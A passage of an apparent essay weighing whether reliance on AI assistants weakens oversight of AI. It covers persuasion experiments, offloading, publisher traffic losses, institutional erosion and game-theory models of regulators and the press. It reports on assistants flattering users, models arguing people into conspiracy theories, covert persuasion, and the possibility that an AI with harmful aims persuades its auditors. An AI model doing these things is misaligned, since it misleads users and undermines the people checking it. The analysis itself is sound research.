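In the Global Dialogues, 44.5 per cent of participants felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, while 4.8 per cent felt less certain. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes from this that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does. It also warns that a system can reinforce false beliefs just by being consistently agreeable.

Greater certainty is not an error in itself. Suppose a man is 60 per cent sure that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and he asks a source that is right nine times out of ten. If the source confirms his belief, he should now be

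0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93 per cent

sure. But if the source agrees with whatever its users already think, he has learned nothing and should remain at 60 per cent. The two conversations might look identical to him.

It isn't suspicious either that nine times as many people became more certain as less certain, because even a perfect source could produce that ratio. If people were 90 per cent sure of everything they asked about, and right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect source would make them more certain in nine cases out of ten and less certain in one. Real people are seldom so well calibrated. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were on average 64 per cent confident of their first answers but got only 49 per cent right, although the researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions.

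The added certainty was justified in some experiments and not in others, depending on what the assistant said. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations worked mainly because the AI supplied evidence, so people who changed their minds this way had good reason to. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect.

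Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue with 3,996 Americans for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than people it had argued out of one, so users' sense that an assistant has been helpful is a poor guide to whether it has misled them. Later corrections reversed the effect, and instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced how much they could mislead people.

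### Whether assistants talk people round

An assistant that could argue users out of their concerns about AI would be a more direct threat to oversight. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. AI moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

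The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Debaters took roughly a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

The field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, is the best evidence on the other side. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation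 moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion working in real campaigns, although any campaign could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

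The two experiments are compatible. AI is very persuasive when people discuss a topic with it, and most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. That is reassuring about covert campaigns, including any that a company might run against its own regulation, but less so about users who raise the subject themselves. The woman asked outright whether the agent was safe, so her exchange was closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints. But the assistant needed no persuasive skill to mislead her, because she had no firm view and was looking for an answer.

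### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways AI could damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion, which includes manipulation as well as unintended harms such as flattery. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking to a machine and may lose the ability to do it themselves. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and both end up drawing on a narrower range of ideas.

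Offloading, which means leaving one's thinking to a tool, is most relevant to whether people keep checking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people give up sooner and do worse when working without it. Earlier surveys found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking, but this is weaker evidence because people who think less critically may use AI more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether human-like assistants lead people to delegate more of their thinking.

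Much offloading is harmless. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of accepting an AI's recommendation of a shop. It also distinguishes beliefs that affect a single decision from those that alter many other beliefs. If an assistant wrongly persuades someone that one agent is safe, that may affect only her decision about that agent, but if it persuades her that AI companies test everything thoroughly, she may discount every later report of an incident.

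Feedback loops could make errors harder to discover. People who get their information from many sources with different faults will disagree, which gives somebody a reason to investigate. But if millions of people ask a few similar assistants, they may all receive the same wrong answer and repeat it online, where other AI systems can pick it up. Yang and colleagues think the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. This is plausible because people who have stopped weighing evidence ought to be easier to persuade, but researchers have much more evidence on each mechanism separately than on how they combine.

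### Whether a few careful people are enough

Most people never checked much. Few newspaper readers phoned a reporter's sources, and oversight did not depend on their doing so. For many faults it is enough if a few people notice. If N people encounter a fault and each independently notices and reports it with probability q, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose one person in 10,000 used to report a fault and, because of over-reliance, only one in 100,000 now does. These rates are invented, but they show where such a fall would matter:

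| People who encounter the fault | Chance of a report before | Chance of a report after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |

A tenfold drop in checking barely affects whether a common fault is discovered, but it makes a rare one much less likely to be. A fault that affects 100,000 people would on average produce ten complaints before the drop and one afterwards. One complaint is seldom enough, because a company can dismiss it as a misunderstanding and a reporter will want several before writing a story.

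The formula also assumes that users notice errors independently of one another. If they all lack the same knowledge, or have all asked the same assistant whether its answer was right, a million users may be little more likely than one to notice an error.

Experts can make up for much of this. They can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, and companies can search millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did after its security incidents. Users could not have helped with the most serious cases of 2026 by checking chatbots' answers, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI was running on its own agents.

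Experts can also over-rely on AI, especially as they use it in their own work. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with harmful aims could use persuasion to influence its auditors. Auditors have some protection that ordinary users lack because they have time to check, their job is to be suspicious, and they often find out whether they were right. But it would do far more damage if a few dozen auditors became less careful than if a few dozen members of the public did.

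### Faults that only users can see

Experts cannot detect some faults because recognising them takes knowledge that is not in the conversation. When a chatbot assures a man that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, an auditor reading the transcript has only the man's account of the quarrel. The two brothers know what that account leaves out. The same is true when an assistant misdescribes a small town's bus service, or gives advice that would suit most patients but not one with an unusual medical history.

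Flattery is one of the faults that users are least likely to report. People tend to prefer assistants that agree with them and, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, they may not notice the flattery. Friends and relatives may be more likely to notice a problem. In the Global Dialogues, one person in seven reported having a friend whose use of AI had led to experiences that distorted their sense of reality. This suggests that people notice such changes in others, whether or not they know whom to tell. It does not mean that one user in seven is affected, because several people may have had the same friend in mind, and none of them was making a diagnosis.

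Agents that act for their users add more faults of this kind. If the woman's agent buys the wrong train ticket, the company's records may show an ordinary purchase within the spending limit. Only she knows that she asked for a different train, and she won't discover the mistake in time to complain unless she looks at the ticket.

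## How a loss of readers, money and authority weakens institutions

The fourth premise is that checks on AI weaken when the public relies less on institutions. This depends on the health of newspapers and other knowledge institutions as well as on how carefully people read their assistants' answers, because a user who notices that her agent bought the wrong ticket still needs someone to report it to. An institution that people stop visiting could lose income, volunteers, trainees or authority, but researchers have measured lost visits much better than any of these other losses.

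### Answers without visits

A free news site earns money when people open pages with advertisements. For two decades publishers let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent readers back. An assistant uses the same pages to answer the user directly, so a publisher can pay for the reporting and get no visitor.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, examined the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that at least one visit to an outside website followed 31.1 per cent of Google queries but only 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions. Some of those sessions were probably requests for a poem or a calculation, which would never have led anyone to a newspaper, but the gap changed little when the researchers compared Google and ChatGPT use within the same household, or compared sessions surrounded by similar browsing.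 The share of visits going to sites funded by advertising was also 27.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google.

People who take up assistants may also search less. Twenty to 30 weeks after households began using ChatGPT regularly, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39 per cent relative to households that had not yet started. The households chose when to start, so a new job or project could explain some of the change. When OpenAI opened web search to people using ChatGPT without an account in February 2025, existing users as a whole did not detectably cut back on conventional searches, but those who had searched least beforehand cut back by 36 per cent.

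An older study, by Padilla and colleagues, followed 2,041 people who took up chatbots in the first year they were available. Their searches did not change for about five months and then fell by 21.7 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Traffic to the 500 biggest websites held up, while traffic to the millions of smallest ones fell by 41.8 per cent.

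The strongest causal evidence concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its links. Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people for *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026) and had them install a browser extension, which removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group and left them in place for the rest. Over two weeks, when a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary links to other sites by 39.8 per cent. The people who still clicked stayed no longer on the pages they opened, which does not support Google's claim that summaries send publishers better visitors. People who saw summaries also did not find searching easier.

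*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall, according to Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic. Earlier Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) showed two-year losses of 60 per cent for small publishers, 47 per cent for medium-sized ones and 22 per cent for large ones. Chatbots made up for almost none of this. They supplied less than 1 per cent of publishers' page views from referrals, even after visits from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year, according to Search Engine Journal.

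A 40 per cent fall in visits from search is a much smaller fall in visits overall, because readers also arrive from newsletters, apps and social media:

share of all visits lost = share of visits that come from search × fall in visits from search

Search supplied about 19 per cent of publishers' traffic in July 2025, according to Chartbeat data reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. The other two shares below come from UCLA Anderson Review.

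| Publisher | Visits from search | All visits lost if search visits fall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Chartbeat's data, July 2025 | 19% | 8% |
| *The New York Times*, April 2025 | 36.5% | 15% |
| Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, 2021 | About 60% | 24% |

The last column holds visits from all other sources constant. It probably overstates the loss at *The New York Times*, because large publishers have lost less than small ones. An 8 per cent loss hurts a business with thin margins but rarely closes it, whereas a 24 per cent loss might.

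### How much of the loss AI caused

AI Overviews appear on about a fifth of Google's results pages, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If each of these summaries removes 40 per cent of clicks, and those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, other websites lose about 8 per cent of their clicks from Google. That is far less than Chartbeat's 40 per cent. For searches phrased as questions, 57.9 per cent of which bring up a summary, the same calculation gives a loss of about 23 per cent. A site that explains how to unblock a sink is therefore much more exposed than one that people reach by typing its name.

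Some of the remaining decline comes from people who have left search for chatbots, but there are other causes too. One marketing firm found that clicks fell by 41 per cent in a year even on searches that showed no AI summary, and UCLA Anderson Review calls the cause unclear.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, looked for sudden breaks in the daily traffic of 30 newspaper sites. They found that traffic declined moderately from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, because fewer people went directly to the sites. Visits from search stayed stable until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, and then both kinds of visits fell. Google also changed its ranking system that August, so the later fall has two possible causes.

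Publishers and Google both have reasons to choose their figures carefully. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent, a figure that describes the worst case. Google's head of search said in August 2025 that click volumes were "relatively stable", which could be true even if publishers were losing clicks to shops and video sites.

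AI has clearly taken visits from publishers, but the news audience was already in a long decline. Social media and video had drawn away much of it, and no one can yet attribute all of the recent fall to AI.

### Whether the loss reaches reporting on AI

Many publishers have used income from articles such as lists of the best headphones to pay for investigations, which can take months and attract fewer readers. When people ask an AI assistant about headphones instead, a newspaper could lose that income and have to stop its investigations, even if everyone who read them stayed.

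News has suffered less than other content. Digiday reports that in a survey of 19 publishing companies over eight weeks in mid-2025, visits from Google were down by a median of 7 per cent at news brands and 14 per cent at non-news brands. AI Overviews are comparatively rare on searches for news. Shi and colleagues also found that people turned to ChatGPT less often than to Google while reading news.

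The technology press is in a worse position, because assistants can summarise its product tests and explanations. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports the drop in Google visits to the publisher, whose titles have included CNET and PCMag. AI Overviews showed Ziff Davis's material 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks it received. Vox Media, which founded the technology site The Verge, began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the collapse of search traffic. Outlets like these would test a new AI agent and tell readers whether to trust it with a bank card.

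*Business Insider* cut 21 per cent of its staff after losing 55 per cent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews launched more than halfway through that period, so the cuts illustrate the effect of lost traffic on a newsroom better than the effect of AI.

Other reporting on AI depends little on search. The Associated Press, which sells its reports to other outlets, and CBS News, which belongs to a television company, both covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia. National coverage of large AI companies will probably survive a further fall in visits from Google. Small local publishers, which have had the steepest losses, may never have covered OpenAI, but they are well placed to notice when a school district's new chatbot gives bad advice. Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, whom Abu-Fadel quotes, thinks such outlets can still appear in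 AI answers when few other sources have the information, but those appearances do not pay reporters.

All these figures measure visits or jobs. To find out whether scrutiny of AI has declined, a researcher would have to count the reporters assigned to AI companies and the faults they uncovered each year.

### Shared resources

Wikipedia earns nothing from advertisements, but it needs readers because some become editors or donors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used the staggered introduction of Google's AI Overviews to compare English articles with the same articles in German and French. The summaries reduced search visits to the English articles by about 5 per cent. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in 2025 and blamed both generative AI and social media.

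If a steady share of readers become editors, 5 per cent fewer readers means about 5 per cent fewer new editors, a loss that would take years to show. The effect could be smaller, because people who look up one date and leave were never likely to become editors.

Question-and-answer sites have less protection because the questions are themselves contributions. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, the site loses both the question and the answer that another programmer would have written for everybody to read. Stack Overflow was among the first sites visibly harmed by chatbots in 2023, and Zhao and Berman cite earlier studies that found that contributions to online knowledge communities fell after generative AI spread.

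This could directly affect oversight of AI. When people ask a public forum why their agent keeps buying the wrong tickets, they leave a record that reporters and researchers can search. If they instead ask an assistant made by the agent's developer, only that company can see how many others have the same problem. The company may well fix the fault faster, but outsiders lose an easy way to find it.

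Assistants depend on these resources too. Eeman told the Reuters Institute that Wikipedia was at one point the source AI tools cited most, and that Reddit and YouTube followed. Hardwig's condition on chains of deference applies here. If the people who knew the answers have stopped posting on a forum that assistants cite, the assistants will pass on older and less detailed material.

### Fewer people learning the work

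Reporters, lawyers and auditors learn much of their trade by doing routine tasks, such as checking names in a court file or summarising a long report. AI assistants now do many of these tasks well. An organisation that stops hiring beginners to do them saves money at once, but ten years later may have nobody ready to lead an investigation.

Hartzog and Silbey write that an institution keeps its know-how partly because each employee passes it on to a successor and adapts it in the process. If software takes over the job, that handover does not happen.

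So far the hiring data give little support to this fear in journalism. Zhao and Berman examined publishers' job advertisements and found that the share for editorial roles rose after ChatGPT appeared. But that share can rise while the number of editorial jobs falls. If a publisher goes from advertising 100 jobs, 30 of them editorial, to advertising 60, 24 of them editorial, the editorial share rises from 30 to 40 per cent even though there are six fewer editorial jobs. The figures also don't separate trainees from senior staff or show how much of the old routine work new trainees still do.

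AI oversight may never face the shortage. Evaluating AI models is a young profession whose members learn largely by using AI systems, and demand for evaluators is growing with laws such as the Illinois audit requirement. A shortage is more likely among overseers who learned their skills in other fields, such as investigative reporters and consumer lawyers.

### Errors under a borrowed name

Part of an institution's authority is people's willingness to act on what it says without checking. AI assistants could reduce this authority by misreporting what the institution says, omitting its name, or mixing its findings with those of weaker sources.

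For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. A third of all answers had serious sourcing faults, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing.

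The graders worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience. A missing source is also a less serious fault than a false statement. The EBU acknowledges in the full report that assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, and models have advanced a good deal since 2025. The 45 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for today's assistants.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that the BBC has reported the recall of an AI toy, when the BBC has published no such report. The user may understandably think less of the BBC when she finds out, because the answer carried its name and she could not see where the error came in. If the assistant left out the BBC's name, the BBC would avoid the blame for such errors, but it would also get no credit when the assistant reported its work correctly. Until assistants' answers are reliable, better attribution can therefore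 harm a news organisation's reputation as well as help it.

The EBU's graders assessed answers, not readers' reactions, so their results show only how often such blame could arise. In DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, Barbara Massing, the German broadcaster's director general, feared more generally that people faced with so many errors would eventually stop knowing what to believe.

Citing poor sources can also do harm. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search did. It also found that references made people trust the AI's results more. A newspaper gains little from careful reporting if readers see it cited beside a careless one and credit the assistant.

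Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, argues that authority passes to the company running the platform under three conditions: the AI's answer hides its sources, it replaces the originals in users' attention, and the platform's rules give the original writers neither a share of the income nor a way to object. A company or a regulator could change all three, since they are choices of design or policy.

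Loss of authority would hurt some checks on AI more than others. Subpoenas would still work, but published audits might not persuade anyone. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) argues that certificates proving a video is genuine are of no use to people who distrust the certifier. A safety certificate for an AI agent would have the same weakness.

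### Hartzog and Silbey's case

Hartzog and Silbey think the damage goes deeper than money or reputation. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as journalism or medicine, rather than the newspapers and hospitals that put those norms into practice. They argue that AI wears down these norms in three ways, even when people use it as its designers intended.

*AI erodes expertise.* When people hand skilled work to a system that seems accurate, their own skills decline. If the system is right, the institution comes to value its experts less and stops training them, and if it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the errors. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI cannot keep an institution's knowledge up to date because it learns only from existing data.

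Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI short-circuits decisions. Their example is a filter that decides which medical bills an insurer will pay. A patient learns that her claim has failed but not which rule it broke, so neither she nor the staff can argue that the rule is unfair. Institutions also correct themselves when somebody inside refuses to go along. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to pass on a warning of American missiles, and the warning turned out to be false. Whistleblowers take similar personal risks. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to object.

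AI assistants isolate people by flattering them and taking the place of colleagues, so people get less practice in handling disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves. About half thought the colleague who sent it less capable and less reliable than before, and 42 per cent thought them less trustworthy.

They apply these arguments to the press. Cheap AI text crowds out reporting and takes more effort to refute than to produce. Journalists under pressure take shortcuts, and readers used to agreeable assistants lose patience with news they dislike. They also argue that AI lacks the courage to confront the powerful and belongs to some of the most powerful people in the world.

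Most of this concerns AI that institutions adopt for their own work, and it could happen or not regardless of how much the public trusts assistants. It is relevant to whether overseers will be strong in ten years, but only the part about readers' expectations supports the claim that public trust in assistants weakens overseers.

### Perlman's reply

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered with the question "relative to what?" His abstract, printed in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, accuses Hartzog and Silbey of comparing AI with universities, courts and newspapers as they ought to be. Real ones are often slow, expensive or closed to the people who need them. Jotwell gives his best example. For somebody who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed help from AI is no help at all. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use separately.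 (He disclosed that Claude had helped him draft the text.)

The premise about expertise is partly right, because skills fade when people stop using them. But a local newspaper that never had a data analyst loses no expertise when an assistant goes through the council's accounts. The claim that AI can only look backwards is out of date, because AI systems now contribute original research. It is still reasonable to worry about whether reporters and auditors will learn to do their work unaided.

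Perlman's question is a strong objection to the insurance example about decisions, since insurers refused claims without proper explanations long before they had AI. It is a weaker objection to the point about dissent. A regulator's staff may be slow and inconsistent, but one of them can still tell a reporter that the agency buried a finding. If the agency replaces most of its staff with software, fewer people will be able to do that, which is a loss even compared with the actual, imperfect agency.

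The premise about isolation has the weakest support. People who think less of a colleague for sending them bad work are reacting sensibly, and they would probably react the same way to a careless human draft. Jotwell's reviewer, Paul Horwitz, disagrees and calls this premise probably the most indisputable of the three. He is persuasive that people have become less willing to accept institutional roles, but his fullest example, the revolt of *New York Times* staff against an opinion editor in 2020, predates ChatGPT. Horwitz also suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that was already under way.

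The three premises do not justify the phrase "death sentence", because they do not show that institutions cannot adapt, and Hartzog and Silbey describe adaptation as what institutions do best. Perlman's reply also has a limit, because institutions that already oversee AI poorly can get worse at it. If newspapers now uncover three in ten serious faults in AI products and would uncover two in ten after losing readers and staff, oversight would weaken even though they never uncovered all ten.

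### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because votes and purchases give people some explicit control over them. People also have implicit control because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to make and pass on their works. If AI systems come to do most of this work, institutions could function without human participation and would have less reason to respond to human wishes. People could lose influence gradually through many sensible decisions to use whatever works better, without any AI system seizing power. Losing influence in the economy could also make it harder for people to defend their influence in politics.

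Needing readers is a burden for a newspaper's owners, but it also gives its journalists a reason to serve those readers, which traffic figures don't measure. If payments from an AI company replaced all the paper's lost income, its accounts would look healthy, but its journalists would no longer have that reason to write for readers.

The argument is a forecast about AI systems that can replace people in most roles, and it overstates how much current institutions depend on being needed. Judges with secure posts, for example, protect defendants who can do nothing for them. Depending on readers also causes problems, such as misleading headlines. Still, professional norms are easier to keep when people outside the profession can punish lapses. For newspapers, those people have usually been readers, who could stop reading.

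### Opting out, licences and public money

Publishers can block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and about three-quarters of the top publishers that Zhao and Berman studied had done so. Visits to their sites fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of blocking. Data from a panel of human users showed a similar but less certain fall, so the lost visits were probably not just the crawlers' own. Some publishers later reversed the decision.

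On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to link clearly to publishers in its AI answers and to let them opt out of those answers. Google has up to nine months to comply. Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will restore much traffic, because a summary built from other sites' pages will still discourage people from clicking. In their experiment, links in the summaries produced only about 8 per cent of clicks, and the summaries did the most harm when Google placed them at the top of the page. They suggest making source links much more prominent.

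Licensing replaces visits with payments, and Google has begun to test it. The money can keep reporters employed, but it does not help publishers win subscribers or learn what readers want, as visits do. Agarwal and Sen also expect large publishers to negotiate much better terms than small ones, which have already lost the most from search. Publishers that rely on licence fees would depend heavily on Google.

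That dependence creates a conflict of interest for a newspaper that investigates AI companies. Newspapers have always taken advertising from businesses they report on, but usually from hundreds of them, so they could bear to lose one. Only a few companies buy licences on a large scale, and each can decide whether to renew. An editor might assign fewer stories about those companies even if no executive killed one. *The New York Times* has the opposite conflict, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles and has a financial interest in how the public sees them. Researchers could test for bias by comparing how an outlet's coverage of an AI company changes after a deal with how coverage changes over the same period at outlets that signed none.

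Wihbey wants technology platforms to subsidise journalism at arm's length. One way to do this would be a levy on AI companies, with an independent board distributing the money among newsrooms. No company could then reward or punish a particular newspaper, and small publishers could receive money without bargaining for it. The companies would still have political influence over the size of the levy.

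Public funding has one good precedent in the EBU study. The broadcasters that examined the four assistants were all public service organisations, so they could afford to have journalists grade thousands of answers without expecting the work to attract readers. But a government that pays for journalism can also withdraw the money, and governments are now large users and regulators of AI with decisions of their own to hide. Subscriptions avoid both kinds of patron and keep a newspaper answerable to its readers. However, they put much of the reporting behind a paywall, so the woman deciding whether to connect her bank card is unlikely to see it.

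## What game theory says about users who trust without checking

An institution could keep its money and staff but do less work if nobody it depends on would notice. Researchers working with The Anh Han at Teesside University have built mathematical models of this problem, in which users, AI developers, regulators and journalists each do what benefits them most. The models are relevant to the fourth premise, that checks weaken when the public relies less on overseers. They also test whether conditional trust could prevent this.

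The method is evolutionary game theory. Each player has a strategy, such as "always adopt", and earns a payoff that depends on the strategies of the players it meets. Players copy others in their own group who earn more, so they need not be fully rational or well informed. If a share x of users adopt AI, that share changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (payoff from adopting − payoff from refusing)

so adoption spreads for as long as it pays better than refusing. An outcome is stable if the few players who depart from it earn less than everybody else and so find no imitators.

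### Why a regulator might not bother

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models encounters between one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts or refuses the developer's AI system. The developer either complies with safety rules or saves the cost of complying, and the regulator either makes an effort to enforce the rules or does not.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
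| x | Share of users who adopt AI systems |
| y | Share of developers who comply with the safety rules |
| z | Share of regulators who make an effort |
| c_R | What the effort costs a regulator |
| b_R | What a regulator gains each time a user adopts an AI system |
| v | What it costs a regulator to punish an unsafe developer |
| b_fo | A government's reward to a regulator for catching an unsafe developer |
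| u | What the punishment costs the developer |
| c_P | What compliance costs the developer |

Suppose that users trust unconditionally, so they take no account of the regulator's work, and that governments pay no rewards. A regulator's gain from effort, meaning its payoff with effort minus its payoff without, is then

−c_R − x(1 − y)v

Effort always lowers the regulator's payoff by c_R. It lowers it by a further v when an adopting user meets an unsafe developer, which happens in a share x(1 − y) of encounters. The regulator receives b_R for every adoption whether or not it makes an effort, so b_R cancels out and the gain from effort is always negative. Heavier penalties for developers cannot change this, because u does not appear in the formula.

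Developers respond to what regulators do. A developer's gain from complying is

u·x·z − c_P

With the paper's values of u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, and 80 per cent of users adopting AI, developers benefit from complying only if more than 42 per cent of regulators make an effort. If regulators stop making an effort, developers stop complying. Users then keep adopting AI if unsafe AI still benefits them, and refuse it otherwise.

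A government can reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch, which changes the regulators' gain from effort to −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v). This works only while some developers are unsafe. In some of the paper's simulations, regulators start enforcing the rules when unsafe developers become common, and developers then comply. Regulators then have too few unsafe developers to catch for enforcement to be worthwhile, so they relax and unsafe development returns. Users keep adopting AI throughout the cycle.

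### What conditional trust changes

In another version of the model, every regulator's reputation is public, and users adopt an AI system only if its regulator is diligent. The gain from effort becomes

−c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

where x now counts users who are willing to adopt under a diligent regulator. The new term is b_R·x, the income that a lax regulator loses when those users walk away. If it exceeds c_R, effort can pay without a government reward.

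In simulations with b_R = 4 and c_R = 0.5, conditional trust led to diligent regulation, safe development and wide adoption at every level of reward, even when unsafe AI harmed its users. With c_R = 5, conditional trust was not enough to produce these results, because b_R·x can never exceed 4, so effort is not worthwhile without a large reward. In some of these runs, conditional trust even reduced adoption, because users refused AI systems that would have done them some good.

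Alalawi and colleagues never put conditional and unconditional users into the same population, but their payoff tables make it easy to do so. Let s be the share of adopters who trust conditionally. Only they leave a lax regulator, so b_R counts only for them, and the gain from effort is

−c_R + x[s·b_R + (1 − y)(b_fo − v)]

This formula extends the published model, and the figures here only illustrate it. Suppose x = 0.8, b_R = 4 and c_R = 1, and the reward for catching an unsafe developer exactly covers the cost of punishing it (b_fo = v). Effort is then worthwhile for regulators if 3.2s is greater than 1, so more than about 31 per cent of adopters must trust conditionally. A careful minority can therefore keep regulators working for everybody. The share needed falls to 16 per cent if the cost of regulating, c_R, is 0.5, and rises to 63 per cent if it is 2. If c_R is above 3.2, even a fully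 careful population is not enough.

Suppose that 40 per cent of adopters used to follow the regulator's performance, and that half of them switch to asking an assistant that never mentions it. The share s falls to 20 per cent, and the regulator no longer gains by making an effort. Just as many people use AI as before and the regulator's income has not fallen, so the change would not show up in its accounts. But if the assistant accurately told users which regulators were diligent, and users acted on that information, their trust would still be conditional and the regulator would have the same incentive as before.

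It is less clear why users would remain conditional. Adopting AI without looking at the regulator gives a user, on average,

y + ε(1 − y)

times the benefit of a safe product, where ε is the value of an unsafe product as a fraction of a safe one's, and is negative if the product does harm. If an unsafe product does a tenth as much harm as a safe one does good, adoption pays on average once more than 9 per cent of developers comply. If it does five times as much harm, the figure is 83 per cent. Above these levels, a user who refuses a product because its regulator is lax gives up something worth having, on average, while everybody shares the benefit of keeping regulators diligent.

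Learning about a regulator also takes time, which the model leaves out. Self-interested users would therefore tend to copy those who trust unconditionally as AI became safer, and s would gradually fall even without assistants. This conclusion depends on the model's random matching, in which a lax regulator's developers are no worse than other regulators' developers. If they are worse, refusing their products makes more sense.

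### Investigations need an audience

Users can act on a regulator's reputation only if somebody finds out what the regulator does. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore add commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can investigate, at a cost c_I, and is then sure to give the right recommendation. Or it can guess, and be wrong with probability p_w. A right recommendation improves its reputation by b_I, and a wrong one costs it c_w. (One sentence in the paper treats p_w as the chance of being right, but the list of symbols and the payoffs both treat it as the chance of being wrong.)

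| | A user follows the commentator | A user ignores the commentator |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator investigates | b_I − c_I | −c_I |
| Commentator guesses | (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w·c_w | 0 |

With a user who follows it, a commentator earns p_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I more by investigating than by guessing. With a user who ignores it, investigating just loses c_I. If a share q of users follow the press, investigation therefore pays on average when

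q·p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I

The paper's runs include the values c_w = 1, p_w = 0.5 and an investigation cost, c_I, of 0.5. With these values, investigation is worthwhile at b_I = 1 only if more than half of users follow the press. At b_I = 5, about 17 per cent is enough. If c_I is 5 instead, investigation isn't worthwhile at either value of b_I, even when every user follows the press.

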